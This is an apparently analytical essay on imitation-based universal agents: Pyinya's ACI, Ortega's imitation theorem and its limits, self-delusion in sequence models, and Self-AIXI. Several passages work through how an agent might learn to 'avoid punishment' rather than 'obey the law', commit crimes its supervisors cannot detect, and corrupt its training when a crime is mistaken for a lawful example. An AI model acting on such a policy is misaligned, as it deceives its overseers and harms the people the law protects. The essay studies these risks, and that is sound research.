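An ACI agent needs examples of right behaviour to learn from. For living things, Pyinya finds them in evolutionary history. Every ancestor of a living organism survived long enough to reproduce, so its actions count as right, at least in the environment where it lived. Domesticated animals are an exception, since people decide which of their actions are right.

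An artificial agent has no ancestors, so people have to provide the examples. Definition 2 describes artificial ACI as an ACI agent whose own actions can only partly determine the probabilities of its policies. It starts with a supervised stage, in which the recorded actions are right by definition. It then enters an unsupervised stage, in which it acts by itself. It can still learn about the world from what it observes, but its actions do not automatically become examples, because otherwise it would treat its own mistakes as precedents. More supervised stages can follow at any time.

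Something must tell the agent which actions count as examples, but neither definition specifies what. The mark "this is an example" cannot be an ordinary observation that the agent interprets for itself, because the agent would already need to know how to treat such marks. It is a separate input that the designer has to keep reliable, much as AIXI's designer has to protect the reward channel. The difference is that nothing in ACI's definition makes the agent try to obtain more of these marks, although a policy it learns might.

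*Beyond Rewards and Values* acknowledges that ACI's learning algorithm can be damaged. It compares a damaged agent to an organism that can't preserve its genetic information after radiation exposure, and recommends that people identify such agents by their behaviour, switch them off and rebuild them. Supervised stages should therefore come often enough that people can still switch the agent off safely. The post leaves a fuller discussion of wireheading to the version of ACI without the first barrier.

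### A robot that makes paperclips

A familiar cautionary tale in AI safety describes a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach into paperclips. Pyinya also uses paperclips to show how an ACI agent would work.

People first operate a paperclip-making robot themselves and record everything it perceives and does. The robot gets no free power or materials, so it has to trade for what it needs or extract it legally, for instance by collecting solar power and smelting iron from sand. From this record the agent learns to make paperclips, keep itself running, acquire resources and obey local law, and how these rank against one another. The law takes priority because, "as long as the robot operator is virtuous", no example shows anyone making paperclips illegally.

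The agent then works alone. Pyinya expects it to make paperclips much more efficiently than its operators, because it can consider more policies and more past experience, predict faster, and find new ways to carry out old policies. It is not clear that the definition allows this, since more computing power helps the agent find the policy that fits the examples, not one that surpasses them. If the operators made 100 paperclips an hour, a policy of making 100 an hour fits the record. A policy of making as many as possible within the law doesn't fit if they could have legally made 1,000. *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* acknowledges the concern that an agent built this way might reach "human mimicry and no farther", and leaves the answer to later posts.

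In the next supervised stage, people judge what the agent has done, saving the right actions as new examples and leaving out the wrong ones. Pyinya gives two reasons why some actions will be wrong. The agent may have learned a policy that matches the right one only while its abilities are limited, or it may change the world so much that no earlier example applies. For example, it might develop nanomachines to make paperclips faster, and these might begin to transform human society. Neither the agent nor its supervisors would know how far to restrict the nanomachines. People would then have to choose among the courses of action the agent offers. Pyinya thinks some choices would be better than others but none would be best, just as there is no best species.

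For this reason Pyinya wants AI to advance no faster than people can adapt and form new preferences for it to learn, which the post calls human-AI coevolution. The post also argues that machines will always need people, because even a new machine with trillions of sensors has experience only of the short time since it was built, whereas the human lineage has billions of years of experience stored in genes, culture and minds. Pyinya seems too confident about this. The argument shows that a machine would benefit from the record of human experience, but not that it would keep needing living people, since it might copy the record once.

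### Obeying the law or avoiding punishment

The first of those two reasons is more serious for an agent that learns by induction. In Pyinya's example, the agent may learn, as some people do, to avoid punishment instead of to obey the law. The two policies lead to almost the same behaviour until the agent can cheat the law enforcement system.

Suppose "obey the law" is a program of 10 bits and "avoid punishment" is one of 14 bits. Their starting weights are then 2^−10 and 2^−14, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of "obey the law". Suppose also that in every example the operator obeyed the law and would have been punished for breaking it. Both policies then give the operator's action a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the odds are still 16 to 1 after a million examples. If the examples have eliminated every other policy, the agent draws "avoid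 punishment" with a probability of 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

That would be a small risk if the agent made only one decision, but it makes a new random draw in each cycle. Over ten opportunities to break the law unpunished, the chance that it does so at least once is about 45 per cent, and over a hundred it is above 99 per cent.

The odds also depend on which program is shorter. If "avoid punishment" takes 10 bits and "obey the law" takes 14, the agent draws the wrong policy about 94 per cent of the time from the same examples. Nobody knows which program would be shorter. Obeying the law requires a description of the law, while avoiding punishment may require only a general ability to predict how people will react, which the agent needs for other purposes.

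Armstrong and Mindermann found a different problem for value learning. Their competing pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy in every situation, so ACI, which learns only the policy, never has to choose between them. The two policies here do differ, but only in situations that the examples don't cover, so other examples could separate them. Suppose the record also includes ten occasions when the operator could have taken iron without anyone finding out, but paid for it. If "avoid punishment" is indifferent between paying and stealing in such cases, it gives each honest choice a probability of ½, and each example doubles the odds in favour of obeying the law. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, so 16 to 1 becomes 16,384 to 1, and even 1 to 16 becomes 64 to 1.

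Learning a policy from examples is limited because operators can only demonstrate turning down opportunities they have. An agent that can deceive the police in ways no human can will face choices for which there are no human examples.

Later supervised stages help only if the supervisors can tell what happened. Suppose the agent meets its first chance to profit from an undetectable crime when the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of "obey the law", and that "avoid punishment" would always take such a chance. The agent acts lawfully with a probability of about 94 per cent. The supervisors then save the action as an example, which rules out "avoid punishment". The agent commits the crime with a probability of about 6 per cent. If the supervisors notice and leave the action out, the odds don't change, because an omitted action is not evidence against the policy that produced it. If they mistake the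 crime for a lawful action, they save it as an example. This rules out "obey the law", which gave the action a probability of zero, and leaves "avoid punishment" with all the weight.

### Is value learning a special case?

*Beyond Rewards and Values* gives a short proof that the two-step view, inverse reinforcement learning followed by AIXItl, is a subset of ACI. Inverse reinforcement learning also estimates a person's policy, but is limited to policies that maximise some value. AIXItl can carry out any such policy. An artificial ACI agent limited to these policies is therefore equivalent to the two steps combined.

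The proof correctly shows that ACI can represent AIXItl joined to a particular reward. A program that combines the two has a finite length, so it is among ACI's hypotheses and has a positive starting weight. But an unrestricted ACI agent would not necessarily come to act on that program, and the examples will often count against it. A value learner can outplay the average chess player it has watched, whereas in ACI a policy that always plays the best move loses all its weight at the player's first mistake.

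Induction takes longer to reject a strong planner if its policy allows for occasional slips, but it still comes to favour a policy that copies the player's mistakes. Suppose the player finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of ten others at random. The copying policy gives the best move a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.05, while the planner with slips might give them 0.9 and 0.01. If the player finds the best move in 20 of the 40 moves of a game, the odds shift towards the copying policy by a factor of (0.5 × 0.05)²⁰ / (0.9 × 0.01)²⁰, or roughly 750 million, which is enough to make up for 29 extra bits of program length. The more mistakes the examples contain, the more strongly induction favours a policy that repeats them.

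Restricting the candidates to policies that maximise a value, as the proof does, would prevent this, but it requires the designer to decide in advance to interpret people's behaviour as pursuing a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that observation cannot justify this assumption. Value learning therefore depends on the restriction, which is no easier to choose within ACI.

The same breadth is also a drawback, because if ACI's hypotheses include planners with goals, the agent may learn one. The most natural program for "avoid punishment" is such a planner, which predicts the likely results of each action and picks one that does not end in punishment. So an agent defined without a reward can still, at least some of the time, act on a policy that pursues a goal nobody chose. Pyinya expects learned policies to be balanced combinations of sub-policies, which may be correct for examples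 drawn from ordinary human life, but the two definitions do not guarantee it.

### Deriving value from examples

Pyinya's later posts reduce ACI to one principle, which *ACI#8* gives as "Do the same thing as the examples of the right things". They also bring back value and reward, which the agent calculates from examples instead of receiving as inputs.

*(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* makes the first attempt. It starts from a history in which the agent always did the right thing and uses Solomonoff induction to infer a probability distribution over the policies that could have produced it. To judge a possible future, the agent pretends that everything in that future is right too and infers a second distribution from it. The proposed utility depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so a future scores well if the policies inferred from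 it resemble those inferred from the right history. Pyinya describes this as turning value learning upside down, since it treats utility as an imperfect summary of a policy instead of treating people as imperfect maximisers of utility.

The utility changes as the history grows, and the agent has to know which new events to add. Pyinya thinks waiting for survival and reproduction to confirm each action would be too slow, and proposes using the utility function to approve new actions. But that function is learned only from the earlier examples, so using it adds no independent check. Pyinya has since marked the post as containing many errors and rewritten it, and has warned that the older ACI articles may also contain many errors.

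The version in *ACI#8* is simpler. The value of a possible world is its probability of being the right thing to do. A possible world here is a string that describes everything that happens, including the agent. If 0101010101 is an example of right behaviour, a longer string that continues the alternation has a high value, because the same short program probably produces both. For an example A and a possible continuation B, the universal mixture gives

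value(B) = ξ(B | A) = ξ(AB) / ξ(A)

Value defined this way depends on the whole history, not just the present state. For example, the third apple in an hour is worth less than the first. *ACI#8* defines a difference in reward as the difference in value between two worlds that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent gets an apple. It accepts that this can't be measured, because no one can change a single event and leave everything else as it was. The post also reinterprets discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight. The value of a distant state is less certain than that of a near one because there are more ways to reach it, and that uncertainty may raise the value as well as lower it. Helium, for instance, could become much more valuable if nuclear fusion succeeds.

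A commenter compared this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's utility theory, in which propositions have degrees of desirability. Akira Pyinya replied that Jeffrey's theory starts from preferences someone already has, while ACI is meant to learn them from examples.

The new definition changes how the agent acts. Under Definition 1, it draws an action at random according to the probabilities. In *ACI#8*, the action with the highest value is the one most likely to be right, and the post likens this to the traditional rule of maximising utility. The two rules can lead to very different behaviour, because the probability of a world also depends on things that have nothing to do with right and wrong. Suppose that the operator tosses a coin ten times on half the days in the examples and leaves it alone on the other half, and that nothing else about the day is uncertain. The world without tosses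 has a value of 1/2. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences of tosses has a value of 1/2,048, and so does their weighted average, which is how *ACI#8* values a state that belongs to many possible worlds. An agent that draws its actions, as in Definition 1, tosses the coin on half the days. An agent that maximises value never tosses it, though the examples favour neither choice, and would avoid anything else with an unpredictable outcome for the same reason.

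### Where the norms come from

A commenter on *Beyond Rewards and Values* agreed that AIXI's standard of good and bad comes from outside, through the reward, but objected that ACI offers no adequate replacement. The commenter argued that ACI "always looks back" and has no foresight of its own, and that its repeated supervised stages looked like a patch that would not scale. Those stages also depend on a caretaker to decide what, when and how to teach the agent. If the caretaker is another AI, something must have taught that AI too, and so on without end. The commenter concluded that ACI could not be a universal model of intelligence and proposed active inference instead, a theory in which an agent chooses actions both to gain information and to bring about the observations it prefers.

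The objection about foresight goes too far, because ACI's candidate policies include ones that look ahead. If the examples show people planning, the agent should learn to plan. It would then plan toward whatever goal the learned planner happens to have, and "avoid punishment" illustrates that risk.

Pyinya answered that natural or artificial selection fills the caretaker's role. Selection filters the examples, so if no surviving example includes staying in extreme cold, an agent can learn from them to get away from cold. Pyinya added that AIXI's norms come from whoever assigns the reward, so ACI is no less universal for getting its norms from the environment that selected the examples. That is a fair reply to the charge that ACI is worse off than AIXI. The appeal to selection also ends the regress for organisms, since natural selection works without a teacher.

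Ancestral precedent is less convincing as an account of what is right. Selection acts on whole lives, so if an ancestor made ten thousand decisions and left children, all ten thousand count as successes, including the foolish and cruel ones. Another reader doubted that survival is a durable guide, because extinctions have precedents too. In *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function*, Pyinya answered that extinct species left no descendants to inherit their behaviour, whereas every ancestor of a living organism reproduced. This explains why organisms tend to behave in ways that once aided survival, but it gives no reason to think that people would approve of that behaviour or that it will work when conditions change.

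For a machine, the selection is artificial because people choose the examples and decide which of the agent's actions to save. They are the caretaker the commenter described, and the quality of what the agent learns depends on their judgement.

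## What universal imitation can be proved to do

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) proved a bound on how closely an agent similar to ACI follows its examples, which Pyinya had not done for ACI. Ortega's agent has no separate reward signal and no built-in planning. It uses a universal mixture to predict what the world would write next in its place, and then writes that itself. Under certain conditions, the theorem puts a finite limit on how many times the agent's behaviour departs substantially from the demonstrated behaviour.

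### Why an agent's own choice is not evidence

AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take actions as given. An imitator has to predict actions too, so each of Ortega's hypotheses is a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. This creates a problem that AIXI does not have, because applying Bayes' rule directly would add weight to the hypotheses that best predicted the agent's own actions.

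Suppose two programs have equal weight and make identical predictions about how the world responds to every action. They differ only in the probability they assign to the agent choosing action A, which is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The agent averages them, so it chooses A with probability 0.5. If it chooses A and counts that as evidence, the weights move to 0.9 and 0.1, although it has learned nothing about the world. Its probability of choosing A next time rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and after a second A to 0.89. If it had not chosen A the first time, its probability of choosing A would have fallen by as much as it rose.

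Ortega treats the action as an intervention, so the weights stay equal until the world does something that the two programs predicted differently. The idea comes from his earlier work with Daniel Braun at Cambridge, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009), which explains it with a statistician who fits a model to data and then simulates more data from it. She would not add the simulated data to her evidence, because they only reflect what the model already assumed. But if the source of the original data sees her simulation and responds to it, the response is real evidence. To interpret that response, she has to take her simulation into account as an input, without counting it as evidence.

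*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008; journal version 2010) turned this into the Bayesian control rule. A designer starts with a set of experts, each built for one possible environment and supplying both predictions and a policy. The agent multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to each percept, ignoring the probability it gave to each action. The agent then picks an expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and takes the action that expert recommends. Ortega and Braun prove that, when past actions count as interventions, this rule has the smallest expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert suited to the true environment.

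Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert when the set of experts is finite and two further conditions hold. The first limits how erratically the evidence can build up. The second requires that experts who cannot be told apart while the right policy is in use recommend the same actions. Convergence can still be slow. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward only after taking the right action k times in a row, and it doesn't know which of two actions is right. A planner tries one action k times and then, if necessary, the other. Because the Bayesian control rule never plans an experiment and draws a new expert at every step, it takes about 2^k steps, or about a million when k is 20.

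### Delusions in sequence models

The same error can arise in any system that learns to predict records of expert behaviour and then acts on its predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in the records contains a prize. A model trained on these records does not know where the prize is and picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like an expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

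The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden fact that influences both the expert's action and the outcome. The expert's action is therefore evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the error an imitator makes when it doesn't know the location but treats its own action as the same kind of evidence.

They also ran a test with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays on 75 per cent of pulls and the others on 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If an imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any other given arm, should fall to a third of their previous value, because a loss is three times as likely if the other arm is the best. But an imitator that counts its own pull as evidence also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert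 pulls the best arm six times as often as any other given arm. Its odds on arm 3 therefore double after a loss.

In one run of 20 pulls, this agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although only five of those pulls paid and arm 1 was the best. In another run it settled on arm 2. In three runs where the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure how often the delusion occurs. It persists because even a loss doubles the odds in favor of the arm pulled, so losses cannot correct the agent while it keeps pulling a wrong arm.

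Language models are vulnerable to this because their own earlier output appears in the same text as everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction to tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers when asked again. They expect the effect to be small when the relevant hidden facts are clear from the rest of the text, and larger when they are ambiguous.

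*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports an experiment that deliberately produced the delusion in a game about opening a padlock with a 15-bit code. The training records came from experts who knew the code and always entered it correctly on the first attempt. Further training on the model's own games reduced the delusion, presumably because those games included failures. Such training works only if the records include how the world responded. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a model's own text to its training data will confirm its mistakes.

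The 2021 paper's own remedy requires an expert to be present during training. The agent chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position. Training penalises the agent for having given the expert's action a low probability, not for the action it took. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough, because when the agent's choice differs from the recorded one, the record does not show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the agent's choice may come from a case with different hidden facts, so more data of the same kind would not help. The paper described learning from records alone as an open problem.

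### One stream and a hidden coin toss

In the 2026 construction, the world can keep demonstrating while the agent acts. The agent and the world both write to a single stream of symbols, and each hypothesis gives the probability of the next symbol after any sequence of earlier ones. What Ortega calls the gate determines whether the agent or the world writes next. The gate is what distinguishes actions from percepts, since the hypotheses do not. An unbroken run of symbols from the agent is one action, and an unbroken run from the world is one percept, so an action can be a single word or a long procedure.

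As usual, shorter programs start with larger weights. Writing p for a program and w(p) for its starting weight, the agent computes

w(p | history) ∝ w(p) · p(e₁ | a₁) · p(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

P(next action = a | history) = Σ w(p | history) · p(a | history)

Ortega calls the first expression the intervention posterior. It contains a factor for each percept but none for the agent's own actions. A demonstrator's actions still affect the posterior, because the agent receives them as percepts. This removes one difficulty with ACI, which needed a separate input to mark which actions were examples. Here the agent only needs to know which symbols it wrote itself.

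The intervention posterior does not fully determine how the agent will behave, however. In a stream of sums, for example, a signal before each answer might tell the agent whether the world will show the answer or the agent must give one. One program gives the correct answer in both cases, while another gives the correct answer when the world will show it and 0 when the agent must answer. Both correctly predict every answer the world shows. The agent's own answers are not evidence, so the programs' relative weights never change. If the two start with equal weight and all other programs have negligible weight, the agent answers 0 about half the time, however many correct sums it has seen.

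The Bayesian control rule avoided this because its designer had already paired each environment with the right policy, so identifying the environment also settled how to act. A universal mixture contains every pairing, so identifying the environment is no longer enough. Ortega therefore removes the signal. At certain points in the stream, called action slots, the gate tosses a coin to decide whether the world or the agent fills the slot, and the agent must settle on its prediction before it knows the result. If the world fills the slot, the agent sees what a demonstrator does there, called a third-party action. If the agent fills it, the agent writes a continuation drawn from its prediction. The counterfactual action is what the world would have written in that slot. The agent never sees it, but it is used in the theorem to measure how well the agent has done.

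Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation (General Audience Summary)*, compares this to a cooking lesson in which the chef sometimes shows the next step and sometimes waits for the learner to take it. The learner cannot tell in advance which will happen, so they have to keep working out the next step themselves. The steps the chef shows correct the same judgement the learner uses when it is their turn.

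The coin can be biased, and the bias may depend on anything the agent can see. But given what the agent can see, the toss must be independent of what the world would write in the slot. Ortega also assumes a grain of truth, and that the world's rule, which covers any people in it, is not a mixture. This excludes a world that contains a second agent of the same kind.

### How the bound works

The proof starts with the slots that the world fills. Let μ be the rule that the world follows. By dominance, the mixture's total expected extra surprise at the world's output, compared with a predictor that knows μ, is at most −ln w(μ), however long the stream runs. Third-party actions are part of that output, and the expected contribution of each part is never negative. The expected divergence between the world's probabilities and the agent's, summed over the slots that the world fills, is therefore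 also at most −ln w(μ). If μ has weight w(μ) = 2^−100, the bound is 100 · ln 2, or about 69.

What Ortega calls the transfer lemma extends this limit to the slots that the agent fills. Take a slot that goes to the agent with probability ρ, and let Δ be the divergence there. Δ depends only on the history before the toss, so the toss cannot affect it. On average the slot adds ρ · Δ to the agent's total and (1 − ρ) · Δ to the world's, a ratio of ρ/(1 − ρ). If this ratio never exceeds some number r, then

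expected total divergence over the agent's slots ≤ r · (−ln w(μ))

One more step turns this into a limit on mistakes. If the world would certainly have written one particular action, and the agent gives that action a probability of q, the divergence is −ln q. The chance that the agent writes something else is 1 − q, which is never larger than −ln q. The expected number of mismatches therefore has the same limit as the divergence. For a world with a weight of 2^−100, the limits are:

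| Share of slots the agent fills | r | Expected mismatches, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1/9 | 8 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 69 |
| 9 in 10 | 9 | 624 |
| 99 in 100 | 99 | 6,862 |

The limit rises because the agent learns about the right action only from the slots the world fills. An agent that fills nine slots in ten acts nine times, on average, for every demonstration it sees.

When the demonstrator's behaviour is partly random, the agent's action can differ from the demonstrator's without being a mistake, so the theorem counts slots at which the agent's probabilities are far from the right ones. The expected number of slots at which the probability of some event is off by more than ε is at most r · (−ln w(μ)) / (2ε²). With the same weight, a fair coin and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 3,466 slots. In the bus example, if the demonstrator always takes the bus, an agent that meets the theorem's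 conditions will wrongly walk on only finitely many days.

This is consistent with Hutter's example of the two doors, because Ortega's theorem measures mismatches with the demonstrator rather than lost reward. An imitator that picks the wrong door has made one mismatch, and its later actions are compared with what the demonstrator would do behind that door.

### Learning any computable pattern

Ortega shows that the conditions can be met for any computable function from prompts to answers, including one that chooses its answers at random with fixed probabilities. In his construction, the world presents prompts one at a time, in an order that repeats each of them infinitely often, and a coin with a fixed bias decides who answers. The theorem then applies, so if the function has only one answer to each prompt, the agent gives only finitely many wrong answers.

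When there are infinitely many prompts, new ones keep appearing throughout the stream, so an agent that has made its last mistake must also answer new prompts correctly. It could not do this by memorising answers, because a table of past sums does not contain the answer to a new one. A short program for addition can compute them all. But the theorem does not establish when the last mistake has happened, so even after a million correct answers, it does not let an observer conclude that the next will be correct.

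A further corollary covers what Ortega calls preference pluralism, where prompts fall into several kinds and a different rule governs each. One kind might call for an apology or a refusal, another for a choice from a ranked list, and another for a plan that stays within a safety limit. The agent has to learn each rule and when to apply it. No new proof is needed, because a finite set of computable rules, together with a computable way of choosing among them, is itself a computable function. But ten unrelated rules of 100 bits each could take about 1,000 bits in total, which would raise the limit on mismatches with a fair coin from about 69 for one rule to about 693.

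Reward maximisation can be one of these rules. If a prompt describes a decision problem and its rewards, and the world responds with the best plan, the agent learns to give the best plan for prompts of that kind. The next prompt may follow a rule unrelated to reward. The theorem explains how an agent could learn reward maximisation from a source that already works out the best plans, but not how it could discover good plans without one.

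A function from prompts to choices can also represent preferences that a value learner has trouble with, such as the common choices in Allais's puzzle and the cyclic votes that Xing found. The agent does not have to decide whether such choices express a real preference or a mistake, so it copies both equally faithfully.

### When shown cases differ from asked cases

The theorem depends on the coin toss, and Ortega describes two ways in which the argument can break down.

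In one case, the agent can tell in advance whether it will be shown an action or asked for one. The example of the sums shows what happens when the signal is perfect. Imperfect cues also weaken the guarantee, in proportion to their strength, because the theorem allows the coin's bias to depend on what the agent sees. If some feature of a situation means that the agent will have to act there 99 times in 100, r rises to at least 99. If it means that the agent will always have to act, ρ/(1 − ρ) is infinite and there is no bound.

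The other way is selection. Suppose an office receives requests that look alike on paper, and it approves half and refuses half for reasons it does not record. If the agent sees a random sample of these decisions, it learns to approve about half. If the office shows the agent only approvals and leaves it to handle the rest, the agent learns to approve everything, so it approves the very requests that the office would have refused. Its prediction record would still look excellent, because it would have predicted every decision it was shown.

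Ortega's summary describes the milder case, in which a learner mostly sees easy examples but mostly has to act in hard ones. The theorem can still cover this if the learner can see which cases are hard and continues to get some demonstrations of them. With one demonstration for every 99 hard cases the learner handles, the limit is 99 times the limit for a fair coin, and with none there is no limit.

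Every slot that offers a chance to deceive the police in a way no human could is assigned to the agent, and the theorem doesn't limit the agent's mistakes in those slots. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the policy "obey the law" there rather than "avoid punishment".

Ordinary training of language models also falls outside these conditions. A model first learns from text that others wrote and then writes its own, so it sees all the demonstrations before it has to imitate them. If anything in the text distinguishes the two periods, a program that imitates people only in the first fits the demonstrations as well as one that imitates them in both. Ortega considers these problems central to interpreting language models that act as agents, which often receive their own output back as input.

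### How far this makes good the one-step proposal

Ortega states that the results guarantee neither reward nor safety. They limit how far the agent diverges from what the world would have written, whatever the consequences of writing it. If the people in the stream lie in one reply in twenty, a perfect imitator does too. The limit also counts every mismatch equally, so if it allows 69, one could be a spelling error and another could be deleting the only copy of a file. Unlike imitators that ask for help, Ortega's agent has no rule for holding back while it is unsure.

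The theorem assumes that the world keeps filling its share of the slots. A mistake that injures the demonstrator or cuts the agent's connection to them would undermine this assumption by ending the demonstrations.

No computer can run the agent either. Ortega notes that for every computable rule of behaviour there is a computable interaction in which it fails. A program can succeed in all worlds up to a given complexity, but its length must grow in proportion to that complexity. A real system could only approximate the mixture, and recent work suggests that it could lose much of the guarantee by doing so.

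Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors that fall slightly short of the ideal mixture. They measure the shortfall by η, the extra surprise in bits on data drawn from the mixture. In an environment with weight w, the total squared error can grow by on the order of η/w. For a weight of 2^−100 and a shortfall of a billionth of a bit, the increase is about 10^21, while the limit for the ideal mixture is about 69. The worst case arises when a predictor matches the mixture everywhere except after some very improbable opening, where it guesses at random. Training hardly penalises this, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, the predictor keeps guessing at random for an enormous number of steps.

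The extra error, averaged over environments according to their weights, is only of the order of η, so it need not be a problem in the situations a system usually meets. For less usual situations, Li and Teng show that if no environment is more than C times as likely in use as in training, the average error is of the order of log C + C · η. Developers can therefore limit the error on a rare but important kind of task by including more of it in the training data.

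Acting adds a further problem, because an agent's choices determine which situations its model has to predict. Suwandi (2026) proves in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that the rarity of an environment and the rarity of a course of action within it can multiply each other's effect on the error. Neither paper analyses Ortega's agent, and Suwandi keeps the policy separate from the model of the world. But Ortega's proof relies on dominance, which an approximation may lack, and without it the limit of 69 no longer follows.

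The theorem still shows that the ideal agent can learn to act from examples without first inferring the reward behind them, which is the central claim of the one-step view. As with ACI, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem does not arise. The bound on the agent's mistakes is as strong as the bound for Solomonoff's predictor, apart from the factor r.

Even with the theorem, an agent needs more than observation. A value learner needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to values. Ortega's agent needs someone to ensure that the actions it sees in the action slots are worth copying, and that those slots are a fair sample of the ones it will have to fill. These conditions are easier to state than a theory of human irrationality, and people could check some of them, for instance by using a random number generator to decide which cases a person handles and which the agent handles. Checking that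 the examples are good is harder, and even when they are, the agent's target is only what the demonstrators would have done.

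## Agents that keep the reward but learn instead of planning

An agent with a reward can look for actions that earn more than its demonstrators' actions would. AIXI does this by planning, which takes an enormous amount of computation. With ten actions and ten possible percepts, there are 10^20 possible futures ten steps ahead, and AIXI works through all of them again after every percept. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this work by training a neural network to predict the moves that their own searches choose. Two universal agents don't search at all. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own future behaviour, and AIQI predicts its own future reward.

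### An agent that predicts its own behaviour

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be following. A policy gains weight in ζ by predicting the agent's own actions, much as policies in ACI gain weight by predicting a demonstrator's. ACI draws its next action from its mixture, but Self-AIXI uses ζ only to forecast what it will do later. For each action a it could take now, it calculates Q(a), the total reward it expects under ξ if it takes a and then behaves as ζ predicts. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fraction γ. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, so it optimises only its present choice.

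This differs from planning in the earlier example, where action R always earns 0.3, while L earns 0 in environment A (weight 0.8) and 1 in environment B (weight 0.2). With two undiscounted steps to go, AIXI starts with L, giving up some expected reward at the first step to learn which environment it is in. Self-AIXI does the same only if it is confident enough that it will use what it learns. Suppose it expects to make the better choice at the second step with probability q. Starting with L is then worth 0.26 + 0.38q, and starting with R is worth 0.50 + 0.10q, so Self-AIXI starts with L only if q is above about 86 per cent.

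The agent always chooses an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the behaviour ζ predicted. That action then becomes evidence about the agent's policy, so ζ learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice can improve on that. Self-delusion can occur when an imitator treats its own actions as evidence. Self-AIXI avoids this by keeping separate weights for policies, which only its actions change, and for environments, which only its percepts change.

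Catt and colleagues also tested a computable approximation on five small games. These are the average rewards per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps:

| Game | Without self-prediction | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (a three-card game) | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |

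Self-prediction clearly helped in the last three games. But both programs still planned by simulating 500 futures before each move. The only difference was that one chose the agent's own moves in those simulations at random, while the other used the self-model. The test therefore suggests that self-prediction makes planning more efficient, but not that it can replace planning. There was also only one run per game.

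### What convergence to AIXI required

The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall relative to AIXI, measured under the mixture ξ, shrinks to zero over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The proof assumes that the true environment is in the environment class and makes two further assumptions about the agent.

One is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies that ζ averages over. This is the grain of truth condition again, applied to the agent itself. Catt and colleagues did not identify an interesting class that meets it, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* later constructed one with reflective oracles.

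The other assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Let Δ be how far the agent's value falls short of the best possible value after a given history. The largest expected Δ that any action would lead to must be at most 1 + α times the expected Δ after the action the agent actually takes, where 1 + α is below 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, the first must be less than about 11 per cent larger than the second.

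Under this condition, an agent that always makes nearly the best single choice is nearly optimal overall. If its one-step loss is below β on average, its total shortfall is below β / (1 − γ(1 + α)), or about 18β when γ is 0.9 and α is 0.05. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition in all but some exotic cases, but they did not prove this for any particular class.

### Sink or swim

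Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He gives an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island would like to reach another island, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the weight ζ gives to policies that jump in goes to policies that then sink. The agent forecasts that jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays. Staying reduces the weight of all the jumping policies by the same factor, so the forecast remains 0.4 forever. The forecast is wrong, because once in the water the agent would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim, but it never jumps and so never finds out.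 AIXI would jump at once, because it plans on making the best choice at every later step. Wyeth reads the off-policy condition as a hidden assumption that the agent already knows it would swim.

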